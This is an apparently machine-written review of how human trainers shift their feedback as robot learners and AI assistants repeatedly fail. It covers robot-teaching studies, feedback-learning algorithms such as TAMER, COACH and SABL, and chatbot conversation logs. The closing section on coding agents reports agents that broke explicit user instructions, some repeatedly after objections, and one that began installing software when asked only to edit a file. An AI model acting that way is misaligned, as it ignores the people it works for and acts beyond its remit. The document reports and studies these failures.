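Hilpert and colleagues suggest that people may give feedback until the learner seems to reach a "capability ceiling", then switch to changing the task or the robot. If so, a trainer who stops giving feedback after many failures may still be willing to help but have decided that feedback is the wrong way to do it.

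The evidence for this switch is thin. Hilpert and colleagues refer to a chart of how the answers changed between stages, but in their discussion they give no figures for the change, and they report no statistical test. Each stage has only 68 answers, spread over five kinds of signal and five strategies, so a few unusual answers could noticeably change the pattern.

The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve, is that nobody in this study gave feedback and saw it fail. The robots were also doing better by the late clips, so if people proposed more changes to the task then, they had less failure to respond to. They had also already answered the same question twice for that robot and may have been looking for something new to say.

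A better test would use the observers' own estimates of how much of the task the robot had learned, which they gave as a percentage after each clip. If the ceiling matters, people whose estimates stopped rising should have been more likely to propose changing the task or the robot than people who still saw progress.

People watching a video can also suggest a new hand for the robot without having to provide one. The owner of a real robot might keep repeating "grip it more tightly" because no other hand is available. But people do sometimes change the situation when they can. For example, the users of the coffee-making robot fetched it a cup.

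Hilpert and colleagues report that some people would have left the robot to learn by itself. One trainer expected it to manage ("by now you should know it"), and another had run out of ideas ("I have reached the end of my wisdom").

### Can people see that a robot has stopped improving?

A trainer can respond to a lack of progress only after noticing it. In the companion study, Hilpert and colleagues found that observers' estimates of how much the robots had learned rose steadily. This alone is weak evidence that people can judge progress, because anyone who assumes that training works would give rising estimates. But observers also thought, correctly, that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm did better later, which a general belief in training wouldn't explain.

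Comments that a robot lacked knowledge almost disappeared by the last stage. If trainers explain things because they think the learner doesn't know them, they should explain less as it improves, and the trainers in the collecting game did. A robot that stayed aimless might keep getting explanations, but this study didn't include one.

Trainers may find it harder to recognize that a learner is making no progress. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot learned nothing from its teachers, but its gaze or scripted responses made it seem to be learning. Teachers responded by exaggerating their actions and changing the timing of their demonstrations. A trainer could therefore keep teaching a robot that looks attentive but is learning nothing.

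A teacher might also make the opposite mistake and decide that a robot has reached its limit when it is still learning. Dallas and colleagues point out that the robot may update what it knows continuously while the teacher notices only large changes in its behaviour.

Asking trainers for a different kind of score can make a lack of progress visible. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 76 people online and 40 in a public space to rate what percentage of a task a robot had completed. The ratings identified behaviour that was harmless but unproductive, and giving them took no extra time or effort. They measure progress within an attempt rather than learning over many attempts, but repeated scores of 40% would suggest that the robot is getting no further.

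What trainers can see also affects where they help. In *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025), 12 people taught a robot by demonstration. Without extra information, they demonstrated where the robot failed. When a display showed where results had differed most from the robot's predictions, they concentrated on those places instead. The study is small, but it suggests that trainers focus on failures partly because failures are the most visible sign of what a learner needs.

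### Do people evaluate before they demonstrate?

Hilpert and colleagues compare their proposed switch to an earlier finding that people tend to evaluate first and demonstrate later. That finding comes from *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (Christofi and Baraka, 2024), a study of 58 people teaching a simulated robot arm to reach for targets. Christofi and Baraka call their results preliminary. Baraka is also one of Hilpert's co-authors.

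This seems to contradict the 2011 experiment that Knox and colleagues summarised, in which people almost always used reward and punishment after another form of teaching. *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011) describes the first 12 sessions, in which people taught a simulated drone to find cargo boats, tell them apart from fishing boats and measure their radiation. They believed they were teaching a program, but a hidden person was controlling the drone.

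The teachers could demonstrate a procedure, label examples of each kind of boat, or send one to three happy or frowning faces. Kaochar and colleagues divided each session into three parts and measured how much of each kind of teaching took place in each part.

| Kind of teaching | First part | Middle part | Last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Happy or frowning faces | 7.5% | 30% | 62.5% |

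If the three parts were equally long, the average demonstration came about halfway through the session and the average face about two-thirds of the way through. So the order is the reverse of the one Christofi and Baraka found. But faces were the least-used kind of teaching, and the percentages would fit a total of only 40 uses, or about three per person. If so, a few people could have produced most of the increase.

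*Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (Kaochar, Peralta and colleagues, 2011), a later study of 44 people by the same group, found that teaching styles varied considerably. A single typical order may therefore not describe everyone well, even within one experiment.

A third experiment helps explain the conflict. Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, had people teach a real robot arm to play minigolf. After every two shots, people marked which they preferred, or chose both or neither. One group of 18 could also demonstrate a shot, mark one as a model or a mistake, or change the robot's speed. They could also change how the robot learned, by making it experiment more or less or by returning it to an earlier shot they had saved.

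| | Christofi and Baraka | Kaochar and colleagues | Beierling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reaching for targets | Finding and checking boats | Minigolf |
| Learner | Program learning by trial and error | Hidden person | Program given a poor demonstration at the start |
| Before the trainer's first feedback | It could try movements | It had to be taught how to tell the boats apart | It could already swing, badly |
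| Rules for feedback | Limited numbers of evaluations and demonstrations | Any mixture | A choice after every two shots, other feedback optional |
| Order | Evaluation tended to come earlier | Evaluation came mostly later | Evaluation throughout, with very few demonstrations |

The simplest explanation is that people can't evaluate a learner until it does something. Christofi and Baraka's robot arm learned by trial and error, so it could produce movements for people to judge without needing a demonstration. The drone's teachers first had to explain what to look for and how to respond to it. The minigolf robot could already swing, and people demonstrated so rarely that Beierling and colleagues left demonstrations out of their analysis of preferences. The minigolf result only partly supports this explanation, though, because the rules required people to give an evaluation every time.

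The limit on demonstrations probably mattered as well. Someone with only a few might sensibly save them until it is clear which part of the task the robot can't manage.

The learners' success may also have affected how people taught. The hidden person controlling the drone probably understood the lessons quickly, which would have given teachers more to praise towards the end and would match the pattern in the collecting game. But success alone can't explain why people evaluated the robot arm early, when it was presumably still doing badly. Either they were saving their demonstrations, or they tried evaluation first because it was easier and demonstrated when it didn't work.

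The second possibility, that people demonstrate because the robot keeps failing, would be a milder version of the switch Hilpert and colleagues propose, with people moving to more informative feedback before they consider changing the task. Removing the limit on demonstrations would help distinguish the two explanations. If people then demonstrated at the start, the limit was probably why they had waited. If they still waited until the robot had failed several times, they were probably responding to its failures.

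Teachers may also follow no single order of instruction and feedback in a long task. *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction* (Torres Peralta, Kaochar and colleagues, 2011) found that the 44 teachers closely mixed testing, feedback and new instruction. A teacher might demonstrate how to identify a boat, praise the result, then demonstrate how to measure radiation. Evaluation comes second within each lesson, but it also comes before the next lesson's demonstration.

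Kaochar and colleagues looked more directly at failure in a pilot experiment. Five people typed instructions to Charlie, a wheeled robot searching for "treasure" among coloured blocks. A hidden person was again controlling the robot. The instructions became more complex when Charlie made no mistakes and simpler when it failed to follow them. This resembles contingent help, since a simpler instruction leaves the learner less to work out. With only five teachers, the result is suggestive at best, and it concerns individual mistakes rather than the same mistake repeated.

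To test how trainers respond when a learner is stuck, researchers could use a scripted robot arm that either improves or misses the target in the same way ten times. Trainers could evaluate, correct, describe or demonstrate as often as they liked, and could move the target or replace the gripper. If failure prompts people to demonstrate, they should do so sooner with the stuck arm. If they then reach the limit of the feedback they can give, they should stop demonstrating after several more misses and start moving the target.

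## What learning algorithms make of feedback that changes with failure

A program that learns from a human trainer needs a rule for turning each response into a change in its policy. Trainers may stop punishing and start explaining, or stop praising a success that has become routine. Depending on the rule, the program may learn from such a change in feedback or be misled by it.

In an invented example, a household robot can leave a dirty mug on the table (wrong), put it in the sink (half right) or put it in the dishwasher (right). The trainer can press "good" or "bad" several times in a row, and the program records +1 or −1 for each press. The trainer can also speak, but the program doesn't record speech.

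| Attempt | Where the mug goes | Trainer's response | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Table | "Bad" | −1 |
| 2 | Table | "Bad" | −1 |
| 3 | Table | Explains that dirty mugs go in the dishwasher | None |
| 4 | Table | Explains again | None |
| 5 | Sink | "Good" three times | +3 |
| 6 | Dishwasher | "Good" three times | +3 |
| 7 | Dishwasher | "Good" twice | +2 |
| 8 | Sink | "Bad" | −1 |
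| 9 | Dishwasher | "Good" | +1 |
| 10–12 | Dishwasher | Nothing | None |

The earlier experiments give some evidence for each of these changes, though no study found them all in one person. The robot's moves are scripted, so we can give the same record to three different learning programs.

### Feedback as a reward to maximise

The simplest program treats the numbers as ordinary rewards. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, it keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward that each action will bring, and updates it after every attempt:

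*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (*f* + γ*V*(*s*′))

Here *f* is the feedback, α is the learning rate, and γ*V*(*s*′) is the discounted value of the situation the action leads to. Each attempt with the mug ends after one action, so γ*V*(*s*′) is 0. If α is ½ and every estimate starts at 0, each new estimate is halfway between the old one and the latest feedback.

After two punishments, the estimate for the table is −0.75. The effect of the two explanations that follow depends on how the program treats a missing number. Some programs count it as 0. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes one such program, by Pilarski and colleagues (2011). Counting the explanations as 0 raises the table's estimate to −0.19, so the program now rates the failure as almost harmless even though the trainer has put more effort into helping.

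Silence does similar damage at the end. The dishwasher's estimate peaks at 1.75, but after three silent successes it is only 0.17. The sink's estimate is 0.25, so the program would now choose the sink. (In a task with more steps, it might also go round in circles to collect praise, as the virtual dogs did outside the house.)

The relapse may not last, because a real trainer would again punish the learner for using the sink and praise it for using the dishwasher. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* tested Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid with simulated trainers whose feedback exactly equaled the advantage. Q-learning seemed to cope well, but the paper leaves open whether it always would, and the simulated trainers never replaced a punishment with an explanation.

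### Feedback as a fixed label

TAMER, the method behind the Tetris programs, treats each response as a label for the action. It fits a function *Ĥ* to the trainer's responses *H* by making the total squared error as small as possible:

Σ [*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *H*(*s*, *a*)]²

TAMER then chooses the action with the highest *Ĥ*, its prediction of the trainer's feedback. If the program keeps a separate prediction for each place the mug can go, the best-fitting prediction is the average response for that place. The original version of TAMER skips attempts without feedback, so the prediction for the table stays at −1 during the explanations, and the prediction for the dishwasher doesn't fall during the final silence.

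Fading praise causes a different mistake. After seven attempts, the sink has a single response of +3, while the dishwasher has +3 and +2, an average of 2.5, so the program would choose the sink. The trainer gave the sink +3 because it came after four failures, but TAMER treats feedback as independent of what the learner usually does. The punishment on attempt 8 lowers the sink's average to 1, and the dishwasher's ends at 2. The program would now choose the dishwasher, but only because the robot happened to use the sink again.

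MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball by giving many rapid rewards that added up to a strong signal. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one reward for this, it drove forward instead.

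Suppose the label for staying still, the right action, was 10 and the label for driving forward was 5. The program treats a single press of praise as a new measurement showing that staying still is worth only 1, so it lowers that label. Once the label drops below 5, the robot drives forward instead, even though the trainer praised it for staying still.

The robot made this mistake consistently, but MacGlashan and colleagues designed the scenario to expose it. A trainer who always pressed the button the same number of times might never cause the mistake. Real trainers, though, tend to give less praise over time, as the people training virtual dogs did over twelve days.

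### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour. It doesn't store a value for each action. Instead, it changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

The numbers θ determine the policy, and π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of the action the learner took. ∇π(*s*, *a*) gives the direction of change in θ that would raise this probability fastest. Praise moves θ in that direction, and punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(*s*, *a*) compensates for rare actions having fewer chances to earn feedback.

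Suppose the robot has a preference score for each place, and the standard *softmax* formula converts these scores into probabilities. It starts with an 80% chance of choosing the table and a 10% chance of choosing each of the others. With α = ½, the first "bad" lowers the table's score by ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 and raises each of the other two by ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability of choosing the table falls to 77%, then to 74% after the second "bad".

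The table below compares the three programs later in the record. Each entry begins with the place the program prefers.

| After attempt | Reward to maximise | Fixed label (TAMER) | Advantage (COACH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Dishwasher 1.75, sink 1.5 | Sink 3, dishwasher 2.5 | Dishwasher 69%, sink 17% |
| 9 | Dishwasher 1.38, sink 0.25 | Dishwasher 2, sink 1 | Dishwasher 81%, sink 8% |
| 12 | Sink 0.25, dishwasher 0.17 | Dishwasher 2, sink 1 | Dishwasher 81%, sink 8% |

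Under COACH, praising the sink and later punishing it is consistent, because the praise makes the sink more likely than it was during the failures, and the punishment makes it less likely once the robot can do better. Fading praise is also harmless, because even faint praise makes an action more likely, and giving no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. This is decent evidence that COACH suits trainers who let their praise fade. However, the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed for.

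Like the other two programs, COACH learns nothing from the explanations, so after attempt 4 the robot still has a 74% chance of leaving the mug on the table. A stronger habit would take much longer to break. If the robot started with a 99% chance of choosing the table, it would need about 140 punishments to bring that down to 50%, because each one changes the scores in proportion to the robot's chance of not choosing the table, which starts at only 1%.

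Few trainers would press "bad" 140 times. On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes the chosen action's score directly by α × *f*, however likely the action was. This would reduce the number of punishments from 140 to ten.

### COACH and delayed rewards

In longer tasks, feedback may concern something the learner did several steps ago. COACH therefore keeps an *eligibility trace*, *e*, a running total of the ∇π/π terms for recent actions, with older actions counting for less. Each piece of feedback changes θ by α × *f* × *e*.

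*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* points out that this leaves out the discount factor γ. In its example, going left in effect earns 4 points and then 10 more, while going right earns 10 immediately. If γ is 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so right is better. But COACH behaves as if γ were 1, which makes left worth 14, so it learns to go left.

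The paper's remedy, *episodic COACH* or E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ*ᵗ*, where *t* is the number of steps since the start of the attempt:

θ ← θ + α × γ*ᵗ* × *f* × *e*

E-COACH starts a new trace for each attempt, in which older actions keep their full weight. The paper proves that E-COACH converges if the trainer consistently gives one of three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, a 1 for the intended action and a 0 for any other, or the advantage. Convergence means reaching a policy that small changes don't noticeably improve, which may not be the best policy overall.

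The case against the original COACH is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says COACH can go wrong with all three kinds of feedback, but the five-state example is about rewards, and the paper later says COACH should converge if the feedback is the advantage.

The proofs also don't cover the mug trainer, who switches from punishing to explaining. Even a trainer who gives only ones and zeros may not help a stuck learner. If the robot always chooses the table, the trainer always gives 0, and E-COACH changes nothing until the robot happens to try the dishwasher.

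### What silence says about the trainer

Suppose the robot puts the mug in the sink and the trainer does nothing. The sink is probably the wrong place if this trainer usually praises correct actions and ignores mistakes, but probably the right one if the trainer usually punishes mistakes and ignores correct actions.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). It describes a trainer with three numbers:

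- ε is the probability of misjudging an action.
- μ⁺ is the probability of staying silent when the action seems correct.
- μ⁻ is the probability of staying silent when the action seems wrong.

The probability of silence after a correct action is then (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻, and after a wrong action it is εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻. The table uses values from Loftin and colleagues' simulations, with ε = 0.05.

| Trainer's strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silent after a correct action | Silent after a wrong action |
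|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% |

SABL uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants. If all three places for the mug start out equally likely and a reward-focused trainer says nothing about the table, the table's probability drops from 33% to 8%.

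SABL must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, and the wrong one can slow learning or make it fail. In a simulated navigation task with a reward-focused trainer, SABL took 65 steps on average to identify the right behaviour when set for the correct strategy, and 153 when set for a balanced one. When set for a punishment-focused trainer, it usually failed. A second version, I-SABL, infers the strategy from the trainer's responses and took 69 steps.

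Loftin and colleagues also asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared at 12 points around the screen. In the first study, SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as numerical reward. Interpreting silence can't explain that difference, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. The second study is better evidence that interpreting silence helps, because I-SABL, which does interpret it, learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

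Across both studies, trainers used a reward-focused strategy in 125 of 227 sessions, a balanced one in 93 and a punishment-focused one in only six. Many of the volunteers had trained dogs, which probably explains part of the preference for rewards. Online workers mostly used balanced feedback. Instructions can also change what silence means. Cederborg and colleagues (2015) told trainers how the program would interpret their silence, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

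Both versions assume that the trainer's strategy stays the same throughout a session. The mug trainer presses no button while explaining a failure, and again presses none once success is routine, so silence first signals a wrong action and later a right one. If SABL assumes a reward-focused trainer, it treats each silent success as evidence against the dishwasher. After five silent successes, it would rate the sink as more likely to be correct, even though the trainer had praised the dishwasher three times.

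Loftin and colleagues compared the two halves of each session to see how often real trainers switch strategies. In the first study, the strategy stayed the same in about 85% of sessions. The most common change, from reward-focused to balanced, occurred in 7%. But comparing halves can miss a brief switch after a run of failures, and the study didn't vary how often a failure was repeated. Some participants described changes that the categories might not capture. One ignored mistakes throughout but began praising only some correct responses as the dog improved.

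### What a record of "good" and "bad" leaves out

In the salad experiment, people who had to choose between judging and instructing the robot mostly judged its successes and gave instructions after errors. A program that learns only from judgements would therefore miss many of the failures.

In another invented example, a robot tries to grip a cup 100 times and fails 60 times. Its trainers judge 80% of the successes and 30% of the failures, and give instructions for the rest.

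| | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Trainer says "good" or "bad" | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Trainer gives an instruction | 8 | 42 | 50 |

Trainers judged 50 attempts, of which 32 (64%) were successes, but the true success rate is 40%. If "good" is +1 and "bad" is −1, the average judgement is +0.28, but it would be −0.20 if trainers had judged every attempt. Because they left some attempts unjudged, a grip that usually fails looks worth repeating.

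The bias gets worse if trainers gradually turn to instruction. Suppose a robot keeps succeeding 40% of the time, and trainers judge half of its failures in the first 50 attempts but only a tenth in the last 50. If they judge 16 of the 20 successes in each half, the judgements would show a success rate of 52% (16 out of 31) in the first half and 84% (16 out of 19) in the second, so the robot would seem to be improving quickly even though it had made no progress.

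Missing judgements do less harm when an action always has the same result. Two punishments are enough for TAMER to learn that leaving the mug on the table is bad, and more wouldn't change the label. The bias matters most when an action sometimes works, or when the program averages over different situations.

If the program were given the rates at which trainers judge successes and failures, it could correct for the missing judgements by counting each recorded success as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 attempts and each recorded failure as 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33. This would restore the 40 successes and 60 failures. But the rates can differ between trainers, and even between errors. People gave the salad robot more judgements for the dishwasher pods than for any other error.

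The instructions also contain information about success. Of the 50 attempts that received an instruction, 42 (84%) were failures, so a program could treat any instruction as a sign of probable failure, even if it couldn't understand what the trainer said.

### The choice of feedback as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to learn from such choices. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, including options the person never mentions. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. The probability of choosing option *c* is

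*P*(*c*) = exp(β × *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β × *r*(*c*′))

where *r*(*c*) is how good the resulting robot behaviour would be, β is how reliably the person picks the best option, and the sum covers all the options.

In this model, praise means the robot's behaviour was at least as good as what the trainer expected, and punishment means the expected behaviour would have been better. That fits the mug trainer well. Suppose the table, sink and dishwasher are worth 0, 5 and 10, and β is 0.5. A trainer who expects the table would praise the sink with 92% probability, while one who expects the dishwasher would praise it with only 8% probability. However, the robot has to guess what the trainer expected.

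Jeon and colleagues then apply the same formula to the choice between kinds of feedback, which they call the *meta-choice*. Suppose the robot has left the mug on the table and assigns equal probability to the owner wanting it there or in the dishwasher. The right place is worth 2, the wrong one is worth 0, and β is 1. The robot would leave the mug there for now if the owner gave a judgement, but would move it to the dishwasher if the owner gave an instruction.

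An owner who wants the mug in the dishwasher would choose to instruct with probability *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or 88%, while one who wants it on the table would do so with probability 12%. So the decision to instruct raises the probability that the dishwasher is right from 50% to 88%, before the robot uses the instruction's wording.

The 84% in the cup example comes from how often trainers instruct after each outcome, whereas the 88% comes from assuming that people choose the feedback that leads to the best behaviour. They may choose whatever is easiest, or the only kind the interface allows. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

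Their model also doesn't include the trainer's earlier attempts to help, so it can't account for a trainer who explains because "bad" has already failed twice. If the options and their results were the same, it would give an instruction the same probability after the fourth failure as after the first.

### Learning from several kinds of feedback

A program could avoid much of the missing-data problem by learning from every kind of feedback it receives. Some methods use a separate formula for each kind to calculate how likely the feedback is under a given reward function, then multiply the probabilities.

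*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, ratings, emergency stops and preferences between two attempts. It uses neural networks to estimate the reward function and how uncertain that estimate is. On a simulated grid with a cliff, where 0 was random behaviour and 100 was close to the best possible, MAVRL scored 100 with all four kinds of feedback and 84 with emergency stops alone, the best single kind. But the combination also had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, a single informative kind often did better on the grids than the combination.

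Combining kinds of feedback also protected the program against errors in most of them. Its score on this grid stayed at 90 or higher when the simulated trainers' preferences, ratings or stops were less reliable than the program assumed, but fell to 38 when their demonstrations were less reliable.

The most useful kind of feedback depends on how much of it there is. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found that demonstrations ruled out the largest number of wrong reward functions when there were only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons between attempts ruled out more when feedback was unlimited. Jeon and colleagues likewise found in simulations that a robot should ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later. These results concern which feedback would be most informative for the robot, but the order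 in which people actually teach varies.

Corrections can also reduce the amount of feedback a learner needs. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a program on directional corrections such as "more to the left". The program learned to predict the correction for any action, then applied its predictions repeatedly to improve the action before taking it. This method needed about a fifth as many responses as learning from good-or-bad scores in a simulated billiards game, and almost a tenth as many in a navigation task. Simulated trainers supplied nearly all the corrections, though a final test used a person's feedback to train a robot for real-world navigation.

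*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that when trainers can't provide a correction, they can still exclude bad actions from the training data by judging them. This is a good reason for a program to accept both kinds of feedback, but accepting both doesn't reveal why a trainer has switched from one to the other.

None of these methods models a trainer who switches to another kind of feedback because the learner keeps failing. MAVRL is unaffected by the order of feedback, which Baur and colleagues describe as an advantage. It is one when combining separate datasets, but order can matter a great deal with human trainers, as it did when Chuang and colleagues shuffled people's feedback to virtual dogs.

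MAVRL's formula for emergency stops comes closest to modelling a trainer who runs out of patience. The probability of a stop depends on the mistakes so far in the attempt, with older ones counting for less:

*P*(stop now) = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated mistakes)

For example, λ might be 0.2, with each mistake adding 1 to the total and earlier mistakes losing a tenth of their weight at every step. The probability of a stop would then be 18% after one mistake, 32% after two, 42% after three and 50% after four. The total resets with each attempt, and the formula predicts only when the trainer will stop the robot, not whether the trainer will explain something instead.

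Letting people decide when to give feedback makes such a model more useful. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which feedback people volunteered was a better reflection of how safe they felt than feedback the system asked for. However, a program that relies on volunteered feedback has to interpret silence. The paper also reviews 20 studies of robots learning from people, in which the most common measure of feedback was the number of responses, a count that wouldn't reveal a switch from judging to explaining.

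SABL could handle switching if its model of the trainer's habits depended on the number of failures in a row. Suppose a trainer explains after 10% of first failures and 60% of fourth failures in a row. If the two are equally likely beforehand, an explanation makes it 86% likely that the trainer has just seen a fourth failure. The program could then try something very different instead of making another small adjustment. To estimate such percentages, researchers would need to record what trainers do after the first, second, third and fourth identical failure.

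## Users correcting AI assistants over several failed replies

Logs of conversations with AI assistants contain many examples of people getting several failed replies in a row. These users are trying to get a usable answer, not to teach, and they comment on the last reply when that seems likely to help.

A user who asks a chatbot for a 100-word summary of an article and gets 300 words may give feedback in the next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such feedback into five categories. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback across 77 conversations.

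| Category | What the user might type | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Summarise this article in 100 words" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Does that cover the last section?" | 24 |
| Supplying the correction | "Too long. Cut it to 100 words" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praising | "Thanks, perfect" | 9 |

Users rarely praised assistants, probably because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, users benefit from correcting an assistant but not from thanking it. By contrast, the robot Sophie's trainers, whose job was to teach, gave mostly positive rewards.

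The scheme has categories for evaluative feedback ("That's wrong") and corrective feedback ("Cut it to 100 words"), but none for descriptive feedback. It would count an explanation, such as "The summary is for a website with a 100-word limit", as a correction, so its counts can't show whether users move from correcting to explaining.

A million conversations were too many to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model to find the feedback. On the hand-labelled conversations, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 were right, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. It put only 38 in the right category and never used the category for pointing out an error without correcting it. The same method extracted 173,859 samples from the whole collection. A set this large may be useful for training even if some samples are wrong, but it is poor evidence of whether people switch from saying "wrong"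 to giving a correction.

### What changes during a conversation

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them.

| User's message | Contained feedback, LMSYS | Contained feedback, WildChat |
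|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Later messages often contained negative feedback, and praise was rare throughout. (The counts don't add up to the totals that the paper gives for each collection, so the percentages are approximate.)

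This doesn't show that individual users become more negative. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Satisfied users also tend to leave early, so those who write a fifth message are atypical, like the programming students who reached a seventh submission.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that WildChat users had a 12% chance of correcting the assistant or rewording a failed request at first, but a 30% chance if their previous message had already done so. They conclude that early failures make later ones more likely.

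Differences between requests could produce almost the same figures even if no conversation gets worse. Suppose 80% of requests are easy, with a 5% chance of a complaint after each reply, and 20% are hard, with a 40% chance. The overall chance of a complaint after the first reply is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. Most users who complain have hard requests, so the chance that a user who has complained once will complain again after the next reply is (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.4²) / 0.12, or 28%.

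Shaikh and colleagues provide some evidence that requests differ in this way. They trained a program to predict, from the request alone, how the user would respond to the assistant's reply. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So some of the trouble, but not most of it, can be predicted from the request.

There is little evidence that users' messages become more specific or explanatory as failures accumulate. In interviews with 16 users for *Feedback by Design* (2026), people described giving feedback only on the latest reply and rarely in detail. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found that average ratings of a health-coaching assistant fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth onwards, while messages became 3.4% shorter. The shorter messages give little sign that users were explaining more, but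 length is a crude measure, and users in the later turns hadn't necessarily seen repeated failures.

People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* responded to breakdowns in ways ranging from repeating their request to abandoning the assistant. Inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and some of them hadn't realized they could give feedback. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that users who kept rewording a request ended coding chats abruptly after repeated failures, and that satisfaction rarely recovered from a bad start.

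Users sometimes end a conversation and continue the same attempt in a new one. Shaikh and colleagues looked at WildChat users with more than one session and found that 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. A researcher who studies each conversation separately would wrongly count these users as having given up.

### Coding agents that repeat a mistake

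Coding agents are AI programs that edit files and run commands in a developer's project. One bug can take many attempts to fix, so their logs should contain longer runs of the same failure than ordinary chats do.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was still broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. In another, the agent started installing software when the user had asked it to edit a file, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Users may repeat an instruction without explaining it because they think it was already clear.

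*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In the largest group, 38% of episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and some agents kept doing so after repeated objections.

Problems also recurred from one session to the next. When a session had at least one such episode, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. Faulty code was 1.6 times as likely as usual to follow faulty code, and badly formed commands were 4.1 times as likely to follow badly formed commands. But two pieces of faulty code can contain different bugs, and some projects are harder than others, so these figures don't directly measure how often the same mistake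 was repeated.

Tang and colleagues report that only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution, and that 91% of those needed the developer to push back. The 91% figure is less informative than it sounds because they counted an episode only if the developer had objected, which excluded most mistakes that agents noticed and fixed themselves.

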